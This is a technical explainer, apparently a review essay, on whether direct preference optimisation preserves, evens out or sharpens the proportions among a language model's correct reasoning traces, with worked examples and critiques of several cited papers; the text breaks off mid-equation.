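# How direct preference optimisation changes the relative frequencies of correct reasoning traces

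## The question, and the terms it needs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers have since applied it to mathematics and programming, where a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers ought to make right answers more common. But most problems have several correct solutions, and a model writes some of them far more often than others. For example, it might solve a quadratic equation nearly always with the formula, sometimes by factoring, and hardly ever by completing the square. After DPO, do the relative frequencies of these correct solutions stay the same, become more even, or shift further towards the formula?

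The answer matters most on hard problems, where a user lets the model try many times. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use synthetic geometry (reasoning about the figure itself) and 40% use coordinates. If a new problem can be solved only with coordinates, a model that has come to use synthetic geometry almost exclusively may fail on every attempt.

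A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. A reasoning trace is one complete worked solution, from the first token to the final answer. The probability of a trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any one problem the model defines a probability distribution over traces, which researchers call the policy. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that the set of traces up to a fixed length is vast but finite, so they can treat a policy as a long list of numbers that sum to one. Two traces that differ by a single word are separate entries in that list. More loosely, a strategy is a group of traces that solve the problem by the same method in different words.

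### The loss

Before DPO, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes a recent example, the Olmo 3 family of open models. The "Think" version went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against the others in its group.

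In the original recipe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. Call the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. DPO then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make this quantity small, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

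Here $\theta$ is the weights that training changes, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is frozen and which DPO compares the policy with. It is normally the SFT model that the policy starts from. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The positive number β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model; Slocum and colleagues put its usual range at 0.01 to 0.1.

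Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

A trace has a positive implicit reward if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference does, and a negative one if the probability is lower. The loss depends on the two rewards in a pair only through their difference. This follows from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards.

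Suppose β = 0.1 and a correct trace is preferred to a wrong one. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural). If training doubles the correct trace's probability and divides the wrong one's by 100, the implicit rewards become 0.07 and −0.46, the gap is 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.46. The pair also influences the policy less, because Rafailov and colleagues show that its gradient is weighted by σ(rejected reward minus preferred reward), which falls from 0.50 to 0.37.

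The reinforcement learning objective that DPO replaces explicitly penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. It maximises reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over traces sampled from the policy. The DPO loss has no explicit KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as implicit in the loss, through the reference model in the two ratios. Rafailov and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping outputs varied and stopping the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Slocum and colleagues blame the same penalty for the loss of variety. These claims conflict unless at least one is qualified, and much of the disagreement over DPO is about how to qualify them.

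### Three correct traces and an exponent

One small example will serve throughout. A problem has three correct traces, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A hundred wrong traces share the remaining 0.50 evenly, at 0.005 each. The reference model is therefore right half the time, and among its correct answers A, B and C stand at 6:3:1. (Real problems have astronomically many correct traces, each with a minute probability, but the arithmetic is the same.)

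If training removes the wrong traces altogether, the probabilities of A, B and C must sum to one. If all three double, to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, their proportions are still 6:3:1 and their implicit rewards are equal. In general, correct traces keep the reference model's proportions exactly when their implicit rewards are equal. If the three traces instead end up at one third each, C's probability has grown almost sevenfold and A's by a ninth, so C, the rarest correct trace under the reference model, has the largest implicit reward.

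A single number can describe where the policy lands. Suppose that among correct traces

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 1 the proportions stay at 6:3:1. With γ = 0 they become 1:1:1, and with γ = 2 they become 36:9:1. Values between 0 and 1 partly even out the proportions. For example, γ = 0.5 gives roughly 2.4:1.7:1.

Slocum and colleagues get an exponent of this kind by splitting the KL penalty into two terms. One, weighted by α, rewards the policy for spreading its probability across responses, and the other, weighted by β, rewards it for writing responses that are likely under the reference model. In their optimal policy, the reference probability is raised to the power β/α. Ordinary DPO sets α = β, so its exponent is 1. For story writing, they tried α = 2β, which corresponds to γ = 0.5.

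The view that DPO keeps or restores the reference's proportions implies that γ = 1, and it rests on the formula for the policy that DPO would reach under ideal conditions. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue instead that DPO drives correct traces towards equal probability, which means γ falls from 1 towards 0 during training. The third view is that DPO favours traces that were already common, which means γ rises above 1. Karouzos and colleagues lean towards this view when they call DPO's objective "mode-seeking by construction", a mode being a peak of the distribution. A real policy may not follow a power law, in which case γ is only the best-fitting summary, and the scatter around the fit matters as much as the value of γ.

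### Preserving is not the same as pulling back

The first of these views can mean either that training leaves the ratios among correct traces unchanged, whatever they are, or that it pushes them towards the reference's ratios. In an ordinary run, the policy starts as a copy of the reference. The two meanings can't be distinguished at that point, because under both the ratios stay at 6:3:1.

Preserving the policy's current ratios and pulling them back to the reference's have different effects once something has moved the policy. Suppose random noise in training has shifted the ratios from 6:3:1 to 5:4:1. A method that only preserves ratios will leave them at 5:4:1 until more noise moves them again, whereas one that pulls back will return them to 6:3:1. A method that equalises will move them to 1:1:1. The same differences appear when the policy starts from a different checkpoint than the reference,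 or when an earlier round of training has changed the policy while the reference stayed fixed.

GRPO with no KL or entropy term can treat correct traces equally and still lose most of them to random drift. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis, it gives every correct trace the same push, so the ratio between two correct traces doesn't change on average, but nothing pulls the ratio back if it drifts. They simulated this on a toy problem with 12 traces, 8 of them correct and divided among three strategies. With 16 samples per update, a single trace had drifted to at least 75% of the probability after a median of about 4,700 steps. With 64 samples per update, this did not happen within the 5,000 steps of the run.

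Whether DPO pulls the policy towards a particular distribution over correct traces, and which one, depends on the denominator of the implicit reward. In Rafailov and colleagues' loss, the denominator is each trace's own probability under the reference model. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar replace it with one constant shared by all traces when they derive equalisation. This substitution changes the distribution that the policy returns to after being displaced.

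### What the usual measures miss

Most studies of variety in model outputs report entropy, pass@k or a count of distinct answers, rather than γ. The first three measures can each change while the proportions among correct traces stay the same. The table gives their values for the running example, with all wrong traces removed in the last three rows.

| | A | B | C | Entropy | pass@8 | Distinct correct traces in 8 samples |
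|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.44 | 0.996 | 2.01 |
| γ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.51 |
| γ = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1 | 2.88 |
| γ = 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.99 |

Entropy is minus the sum of each trace's probability times the logarithm of that probability, and it is larger when probability is spread more evenly. It drops by about three quarters in the γ = 1 row, where the proportions among correct traces don't change. It drops by two thirds even when training makes the correct traces equally likely. Nearly all of the fall comes from removing a hundred wrong traces. A finding that DPO "reduces entropy" is therefore compatible with any of the three views. Karouzos and colleagues deal with this by measuring variety twice, once over all 16 sampled outputs and once over only the correct ones, and treating the difference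 as variety among errors.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most people now use. They draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average over problems. The tempting shortcut of plugging the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate, as they show. On a single problem pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. How A, B and C divide that total drops out of the formula, which is why the table has a 1 in three rows with very different policies. *LUMOS* (2026) lists the same limitation: the measure takes no account of variety among correct solutions or of how probability spreads over responses.

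Across many problems, average pass@k does depend indirectly on variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) derives an upper limit on average pass@k that falls when mean accuracy falls, and also when accuracy varies more from problem to problem. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average pass@8 is 0.996. If it always solves one and never solves the other, its average single-try accuracy is still one half, but its average pass@8 is 0.5. A model that has settled on one strategy per problem will look more like the second case. A drop in pass@k can therefore be a symptom of lost variety, but it does not show whether the correct traces for any given problem became more or less similar. A rise in pass@k may reflect only better accuracy.

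The number of distinct correct solutions depends on accuracy as well as on how the correct answers are distributed, as the last column shows. It rises from 2.01 to 2.51 when training keeps the 6:3:1 ratio and only removes errors, because more of the eight samples are correct. It barely changes (2.01 to 1.99) when γ = 2 cuts C's share of the correct answers from 10% to 2%. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) separates the two effects with a measure, PCMD, that depends only on the distribution over correct solution types. PCMD requires at least two verified answers per problem, so hard problems tend to drop out of the sample, and a comparison of two models may partly reflect which problems each could solve twice.

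Frequencies can also be counted over strategies instead of individual traces. If A and B were one factoring argument in two wordings and C a different method, the reference model would split its correct answers 9:1 between the two strategies. Making the three traces equally frequent would give 2:1, which still favours the method with more wordings. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's toy example, the strategies have 3, 3 and 2 correct traces, so making all eight equally frequent leaves the last strategy with a quarter of the total. Karouzos and colleagues find this gap between wording and meaning in Olmo 3, where wording stays varied while meaning converges, but they remove the reasoning before measuring, so their figures describe final answers and not traces.

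### The slope test

A more direct test takes one problem, collects many correct traces for it, and computes the log-probability of each under the reference and under the trained policy. This requires access to both models, but it doesn't depend on either model happening to sample a particular trace, because both can score text they did not generate. When the policy's log-probability is plotted against the reference's, the slope of the line through the points is γ. Removing wrong traces shifts the whole line upwards (by log 2 in the running example) without changing its slope. The shift differs from one problem to the next, so each problem needs its own fit.

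If the traces are sampled from the trained policy, the rare ones in the sample will mostly be those that training happened to favour, which flattens the slope. Sampling from the reference model avoids this. Trace length can also distort the slope. Long traces have low probability under both models, so if training favours longer answers for some unrelated reason, the slope drops below 1 and looks like equalisation. Comparing traces of similar length helps.

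Even a clean slope of 1 can't show whether training left the proportions alone or would restore them if they shifted, because a policy that begins as a copy of the reference already has a slope of exactly 1. Telling these apart requires starting the policy at different proportions, say 5:4:1, and checking after training whether it has returned to the reference's proportions.

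## First answer: DPO keeps the reference model's proportions

The case for this answer starts from the reinforcement learning objective that DPO replaces, because that objective has an exact solution. For a prompt $x$, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for trace $y$, and the second sum is the KL divergence. For now, we assume the policy can give the traces any probabilities that sum to one.

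Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, solve this by defining a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so only $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

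Dividing the formula for one trace by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two traces have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and they keep exactly the ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. When a checker gives every correct trace a reward of 1 and every wrong trace 0, γ = 1 among the correct traces.

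### The running example at several values of β

In the running example, A, B and C earn a reward of 1 and the hundred wrong traces earn 0. With β = 0.5, each correct trace's probability is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.39, before normalisation.

| | All correct traces | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 3.44 |
| β = 1 | 0.731 | 0.439 | 0.219 | 0.073 | 2.48 |
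| β = 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.528 | 0.264 | 0.088 | 1.71 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.90 |

Lowering β makes the policy more accurate and reduces its entropy, but A, B and C stay at 6:3:1 in every row. As β approaches 0, the policy approaches what Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. The filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any distribution that gives only correct answers.

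Equally accurate policies earn the same reward, so only the penalty separates their scores. Suppose three policies are each right 88.1% of the time and β = 0.5. The policy that splits that probability 6:3:1 among the correct traces scores 0.717 on the objective. The one that splits it evenly scores 0.611, and the one that puts it all on A scores 0.492, slightly less than the untrained reference model's 0.5.

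The policy's accuracy at a given β depends on how often the reference model is right. By Dymetman's formula, the policy reaches 90% accuracy at a β of about 0.45 if the reference model is right half the time, and at about 0.23 if the reference model is right one time in ten.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for π* is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible trace. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing it by using the Bradley–Terry model, in which preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards. Under the formula, a trace's reward is its implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The second term is the same for every trace that answers the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. A rater therefore prefers the first trace to the second with probability $\sigma(h_1 - h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their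 implicit rewards when π* is the policy.

DPO replaces π* with the trainable policy and adjusts its weights to make the collected preferences as probable as possible. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of each preference's probability, averaged over pairs. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every set of Bradley–Terry preferences has a policy that represents it in this way, so the substitution doesn't limit which of these preferences DPO can represent.

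In the running example, correct traces have a reward of 1 and wrong traces have a reward of 0, so raters prefer a correct trace to a wrong one σ(1) = 73.1% of the time. At the optimum for β = 0.5, A has an implicit reward of 0.5 × log(0.528/0.300) = 0.28, and so do B and C. Each wrong trace has an implicit reward of −0.72. The gap is 1, which matches the difference in rewards.

DPO can reach this result without comparing two correct traces. If A and B are each preferred to the same wrong trace 73.1% of the time, both must have an implicit reward 1 higher than that trace's, so their rewards are equal.

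In the ideal case, DPO also restores the reference proportions if they are disturbed. Suppose noise has moved the correct traces from 6:3:1 to 5:4:1 while their total stays at 0.881. A's lead over a wrong trace has shrunk to 0.91, so the policy now implies that A should win 71.3% of comparisons. B's lead has grown to 1.14, which implies 75.8%. In the labels, each wins 73.1%, so training raises A and lowers B until the ratio is 6:3:1 again. The downward push on B comes from the 26.9% of comparisons it loses to the wrong trace.

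### What has to be true

The argument that DPO ends at π* rests on four conditions:

- **Finite rewards.** A finite gap in reward means that the worse trace sometimes wins. If the labels come from a checker and the right answer always wins, no finite gap fits them, and the force that lowered B in the example above is missing.
- **Bradley–Terry preferences.** A single reward for each trace must account for all the comparisons. If raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards can do that.
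- **Full coverage.** The pairs must include every trace and link them all through comparisons. Suppose C appears in no pair. The policy could then raise C from 0.088 to 0.40 and shrink everything else in proportion. Every gap in the training data would stay the same, and so would the loss, but C would now be more common than A.
- **A model that can express the optimum.** Rafailov and colleagues derive π* for a policy that can set each trace's probability separately. In a real network, changing one trace's probability changes those of others too. Training must also actually find the optimum.

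Correct traces must also earn equal rewards for the proportions to stay the same. A checker that scores only the final answer guarantees this, but human raters don't, because they may prefer one style of proof to another.

Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence that DPO gets close to the optimum in practice. They trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the true reward. Over 22 runs of several methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO learned from the true reward. Since π* earns the most reward possible for its divergence, a method that gets close to it should produce this pattern.

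But the test is weak evidence about proportions. In the running example, moving from 6:3:1 to 5:4:1 leaves the reward unchanged and raises the KL divergence from about 0.33 to 0.35, a change that would hardly show on a plot of reward against divergence.

### The same formula as an objection

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, accept the formula for π* but regard its implication as a defect. Their project page states that when rewards are equal, lowering β does not make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. In the running example, accuracy can reach 100%, but C's probability still can't exceed 0.10. A correct trace with a probability of one in a million under the same reference model could reach at most two in a million. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that more computing power, better data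 and perfect optimisation would not change this, because the optimum itself is concentrated.

They also object that small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. In DPO, if raters prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, the difference in reward is 0.1. At β = 0.1, this turns a 2:1 ratio of A to B into 5.4:1. At β = 0.01, the low end of the usual range, it becomes about 44,000:1. A slight preference for one style among correct answers is then enough to wipe out the others, even when every step of the derivation works as intended.

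"Collapse" means something different in each of these objections. In the 52.5% case, training removes variety that the reference model had. With equal rewards, a model that starts with little variety among its correct traces stays that way, and one that uses several methods about equally continues to do so. *SAGE* (2026) lists "mode sharpening" and "low-density suppression" as consequences of the formula, but neither term fits what happens among correct traces with equal rewards. C's share of the correct answers doesn't change, and its overall probability rises from 0.050 to 0.088.

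*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the formula to argue the opposite. It proves that if the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but it only guarantees a probability above zero. A solution with a probability of two in a million almost certainly won't appear in 100 samples.

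An ordinary checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so this objective does not even out their frequencies. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes a common correct answer as an anchor and raises the rewards of rarer correct ones until all have the same probability at the optimum. With β = 0.5 in the running example, B's reward would have to be 1.35 and C's 1.90, and each of the three traces would then have a probability of 0.31. They report that the change made the outputs of language models and a chemical model more diverse without reducing quality.

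### When training cannot reach the optimum

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, ran a simulation in which the policy chose among 100 actions. Two separate blocks of 25 actions earned the same reward and the rest earned nothing. GRPO with a KL penalty kept both blocks in use at every positive β they tried. They also tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer guides the training. This method settled on whichever block the starting policy slightly favoured, whatever the β. Whether training on correct answers keeps several equally good solutions therefore depends on the objective.

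Even with equal rewards, the reward term may work against the KL penalty during training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse exact gradient ascent on the scores (logits) that determine the probabilities. Each outcome's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. At the start of the running example, every correct trace has an advantage of 0.5, so A's score rises at 0.15 and B's at 0.075, which widens the gap between them. In their view the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". That is fair as a description of the training path, but a policy free to set every probability still has its optimum at 6:3:1, where the reward term and the penalty balance. DPO also lacks this particular feedback, because its update to the two scores in a given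 pair is not multiplied by the policy's own probabilities.

Dymetman studies a case where the policy can't set every probability freely. His toy problem has 27 possible sequences, each made of three tokens from the set 0, 1, 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine are correct. The reference model conditions each token on all the earlier ones and produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy conditions the last token only on the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman maximises reward minus the KL penalty by gradient ascent, computing everything exactly.

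| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

As β fell, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, but almost all variety disappeared. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives roughly 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The trained policy gives those six almost none. The pattern was the same across eight random reference models, with accuracy averaging 99.6% and entropy 0.23 at β = 0.02.

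Dymetman's explanation is that the objective weights differences in KL divergence by β but counts accuracy in full. In the running example at β = 0.5, moving from 6:3:1 to 5:4:1 lowers the objective by about 0.011, which a gain of about one percentage point in accuracy would offset. At β = 0.01, a gain of 0.024 percentage points would be enough. When a model can't both be fully accurate and match the reference's proportions, training with a small β therefore favours accuracy.

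The restriction on the policy explains only part of the collapse. A policy of this kind that is always correct can use at most three sequences, because each middle token fixes the last token and so can follow only one first token. That explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. A policy that picks the first token at random and then copies it twice is also always correct, and with suitable probabilities it has a smaller KL divergence from the reference than one that always writes 000. It therefore scores higher at every β, so gradient ascent must have missed it. Dymetman found a similar failure when he removed the restriction. The policy could now express the filtered model, but it still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

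Dymetman's alternatives also have drawbacks. The restricted policy that best covers the filtered model, measured by the KL divergence of the filtered model from the policy, is right only about 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference. Large language models can use every earlier token, so this restriction doesn't apply to them. Dymetman cites proofs that some filtered models can't be represented exactly by any standard language model, but his experiment can't show how far a large model would fall short on real problems.

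The experiment also studies reinforcement learning, not DPO, and the two methods are equivalent only at an optimum the model can reach. If the model falls short of that optimum, reinforcement learning favours the reachable policy with the smallest KL divergence from π*, whereas DPO favours the one that best predicts the labels on its training pairs. These two policies may divide their probability among the correct traces quite differently.

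## Second answer: DPO makes correct traces equally likely

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that DPO pushes the ratio between two correct traces towards 1:1, whatever its starting value. They examine which way each training step moves the ratio, whereas the first answer depends on where training ends.

### Training as a flow of probability

In their theory, the policy is a list of trace probabilities that changes continuously over time. Each trace $i$ has a score $\phi_i$, which depends on the training method and sometimes on the current policy. The logarithm of a trace's probability rises at a rate equal to its score minus the policy's average score, so traces with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores become less likely. Biologists use the same rule, the replicator equation, to describe competing types in a population.

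Subtracting the equation for one trace from the equation for another removes the average, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \phi_i - \phi_j - \varepsilon \log\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the policy's probability for trace $i$, and ε is the weight of an optional entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. The last term always shrinks the log-ratio towards zero, where the two traces are equally likely. Without the bonus, only the difference in scores changes the ratio. Wrong traces affect the ratio between two correct ones only if they affect that difference.

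### Three methods and three scores

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar apply this equation to DPO, GRPO and STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). In STaR, a model writes solutions and is then trained to imitate those that reach the right answer. The table gives each method's scores at the start of the running example, omitting terms that are the same for all three traces.

| | A (0.30) | B (0.15) | C (0.05) | Rate of change of log(A/B) |
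|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.17 |

With STaR, a correct trace's score is its share of the correct answers. Trace A makes up 60% of them, so STaR trains the model on it most often and makes it even more common. Any lead therefore grows, and without an entropy bonus one trace eventually makes up all the correct answers, an outcome Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar call "winner-takes-all".

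GRPO gives every correct trace the same score, so the ratio of any two correct traces' probabilities changes only through sampling noise. An entropy bonus would make the log of this ratio decay exponentially, halving every 0.69/ε units of time.

DPO's row runs the other way, because the rarest correct trace has the highest score. Its numbers come from a function that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar call $g$:

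$$g(\log p_i) = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\log p_i - \ell_0)\big)$$

A correct trace scores $g$ and a wrong one scores $-g$. The constant $\ell_0$ is the same reference level for all traces. The table uses β = 1 and $\ell_0 = \log 0.15$, chosen to make the differences easy to see.

As a trace becomes more likely, $g$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. So if A is more likely than B, A has a lower score, and the ratio of A to B shrinks until the two traces are equally likely and their scores are equal. If the ratio were then disturbed, it would return to 1 under this version of DPO, whereas GRPO would leave it changed. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add that sampling noise may still leave a few correct traces dominant.

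The idea behind $g$ is partly right, because DPO gives less weight to a pair once the policy ranks it correctly. Whether this makes correct traces equally likely depends on how the loss measures a correct ranking, and on whether it treats a trace that was common from the start as one that training has already made more likely.

The proof that training converges from any starting point to equal correct traces also needs an entropy bonus, with ε greater than β/4. Such a bonus would equalise the correct traces under GRPO as well. The proof needs it because $g$ has the opposite effect among wrong traces. It pushes a rare wrong trace down harder than a common one, so without the bonus their proportions grow more uneven.

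### Equal traces are not equal methods

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar call this equalisation "homogenization" and list it as one of three ways in which training loses useful diversity, because it makes traces equally likely regardless of what they contain.

Suppose one strategy has a single correct trace with probability 0.30, and another has three near-identical correct traces with probability 0.10 each, so the two strategies start equally likely. With the settings in the table, the single trace has a score of 0.33 and each of the three has a score of 0.60, so the second strategy becomes more common until it is three times as common as the first.

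They also warn that making correct traces equally likely moves probability towards longer traces, which usually start out less likely. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3, a 200-token solution has a log-probability of −60 and a 400-token solution has −120. To make the two equally likely, training would have to raise the probability of the longer solution relative to the shorter one by a factor of about $10^{26}$.

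A language model that made every correct trace equally likely would almost always write solutions close to the maximum length, which would be absurd. This is because there are vastly more long correct solutions than short ones, since a model can always restate a step or add a redundant check. The claim is more plausible if it describes the direction of change rather than the endpoint, so that DPO would make rare correct traces less rare among those of similar length.

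They propose a training objective that penalises the policy for concentrating on similar correct traces. It requires a separate measure of how similar two solutions are, which in mathematics might be based on the steps or lemmas they share.

### The simulation

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the three predictions on the 12-trace toy problem described earlier. They ran each method for 5,000 steps with five random seeds. The policy was a list of 12 probabilities, not a language model.

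DPO evened out the probabilities of the three strategies early in training and left no probability on wrong traces. STaR collapsed onto one trace almost immediately, while GRPO drifted slowly, as described earlier.

The DPO result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the score in the simulation is not $g$. For each correct trace it is

$$\phi_i = -\log \hat p_i$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the trace's frequency in the current batch of samples. There is no reference model in this formula, not even the constant $\ell_0$. Except for sampling noise, it is the same as an entropy bonus with ε = 1 that applies only to correct traces. The entropy weights they used elsewhere in these runs were 0 and 0.0003. A bonus more than 3,000 times larger will of course even out the probabilities, whether or not DPO does.

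The score also has an odd effect on traces that don't appear in a batch. Their frequency is zero, which has no logarithm, so the simulation replaces it with $10^{-12}$ and the score becomes 27.6, compared with 2.8 for a trace that appears once among 16 samples. With the simulation's step size, one update multiplies the missing trace's probability by about 42 relative to the other's. In real DPO, the loss doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a trace that appears in no pair. More generally, the simulation doesn't weight the score by how often a trace appears in the training pairs, although in practice common traces may appear in many more of them.

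Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also ran a second version of each method that works more like the actual algorithm. For DPO, it draws pairs from the batch and updates the policy to fit preferences between them. This version allows ties, which the standard DPO loss does not, and its description doesn't mention a reference model. It evened out the strategies at about the same time as the first version, but this is not an independent check, because they had tuned its step size, number of pairs and tie setting to make its updates point in the same direction as the first version's. Even after tuning, the two versions' updates mostly pushed the same ratios up or down but differed considerably in overall direction.

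### Giving each trace its own reference probability

With the preferred trace's log-probability separated out, the weight that DPO's gradient gives a pair is

$$1 - \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - L\big]\Big), \qquad L = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

This has the same form as $g$, with $L$ in place of $\ell_0$. The second part of $L$ comes from the wrong trace, so it is the same for all correct traces paired with the same wrong trace. It changes during training, but at any given moment a single constant can replace it. The first part is different for every correct trace. At the start of the running example, $L$ is log 0.30 for A and log 0.05 for C. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the same level for both.

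They do not work out what happens when each trace keeps its own reference probability, so the calculation here checks their argument and is not their result. The table compares the two versions of the score at β = 1, with the correct traces' total probability held at 0.5 and the wrong traces left at their reference probabilities.

| Current ratio A:B:C | Scores with one constant level | Scores with each trace's own reference |
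|---|---|---|
| 6:3:1 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 5:4:1 | 0.38, 0.43, 0.75 | 0.55, 0.43, 0.50 |
| 1:1:1 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.64, 0.47, 0.23 |

The scores are equal only at 1:1:1 when they use one constant level for every trace, but at 6:3:1 when they use each trace's own reference probability. With the reference probabilities, if noise moves the ratio to 5:4:1, A gets the largest push and B the smallest, which moves the ratio back towards 6:3:1. A policy that starts with equal probabilities also moves away from them, because A has the highest score and C the lowest.

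Both columns use the same decreasing function. In the corrected version, it compares how far training has raised each trace above its reference probability, so it evens out the implicit rewards instead of the probabilities, as in the first answer.

This correction also removes most of the length effect. A long solution has a low probability under both the policy and the reference model, but the ratio of the two probabilities need not depend on its length.

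The two versions agree when the reference model gives every correct trace the same probability, because restoring the reference's proportions then makes the traces equally likely. The constant version would also fit a loss with no reference model. The theorem is correct for the score the paper defines, but that score describes ordinary DPO only when the reference model's probabilities for correct traces are equal.

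Their broader framework gives the same result when it includes a KL penalty. Let κ be the weight of the penalty. If two correct traces, $a$ and $b$, earn the same reward, the equation for their ratio becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \kappa \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} - (\kappa + \varepsilon)\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

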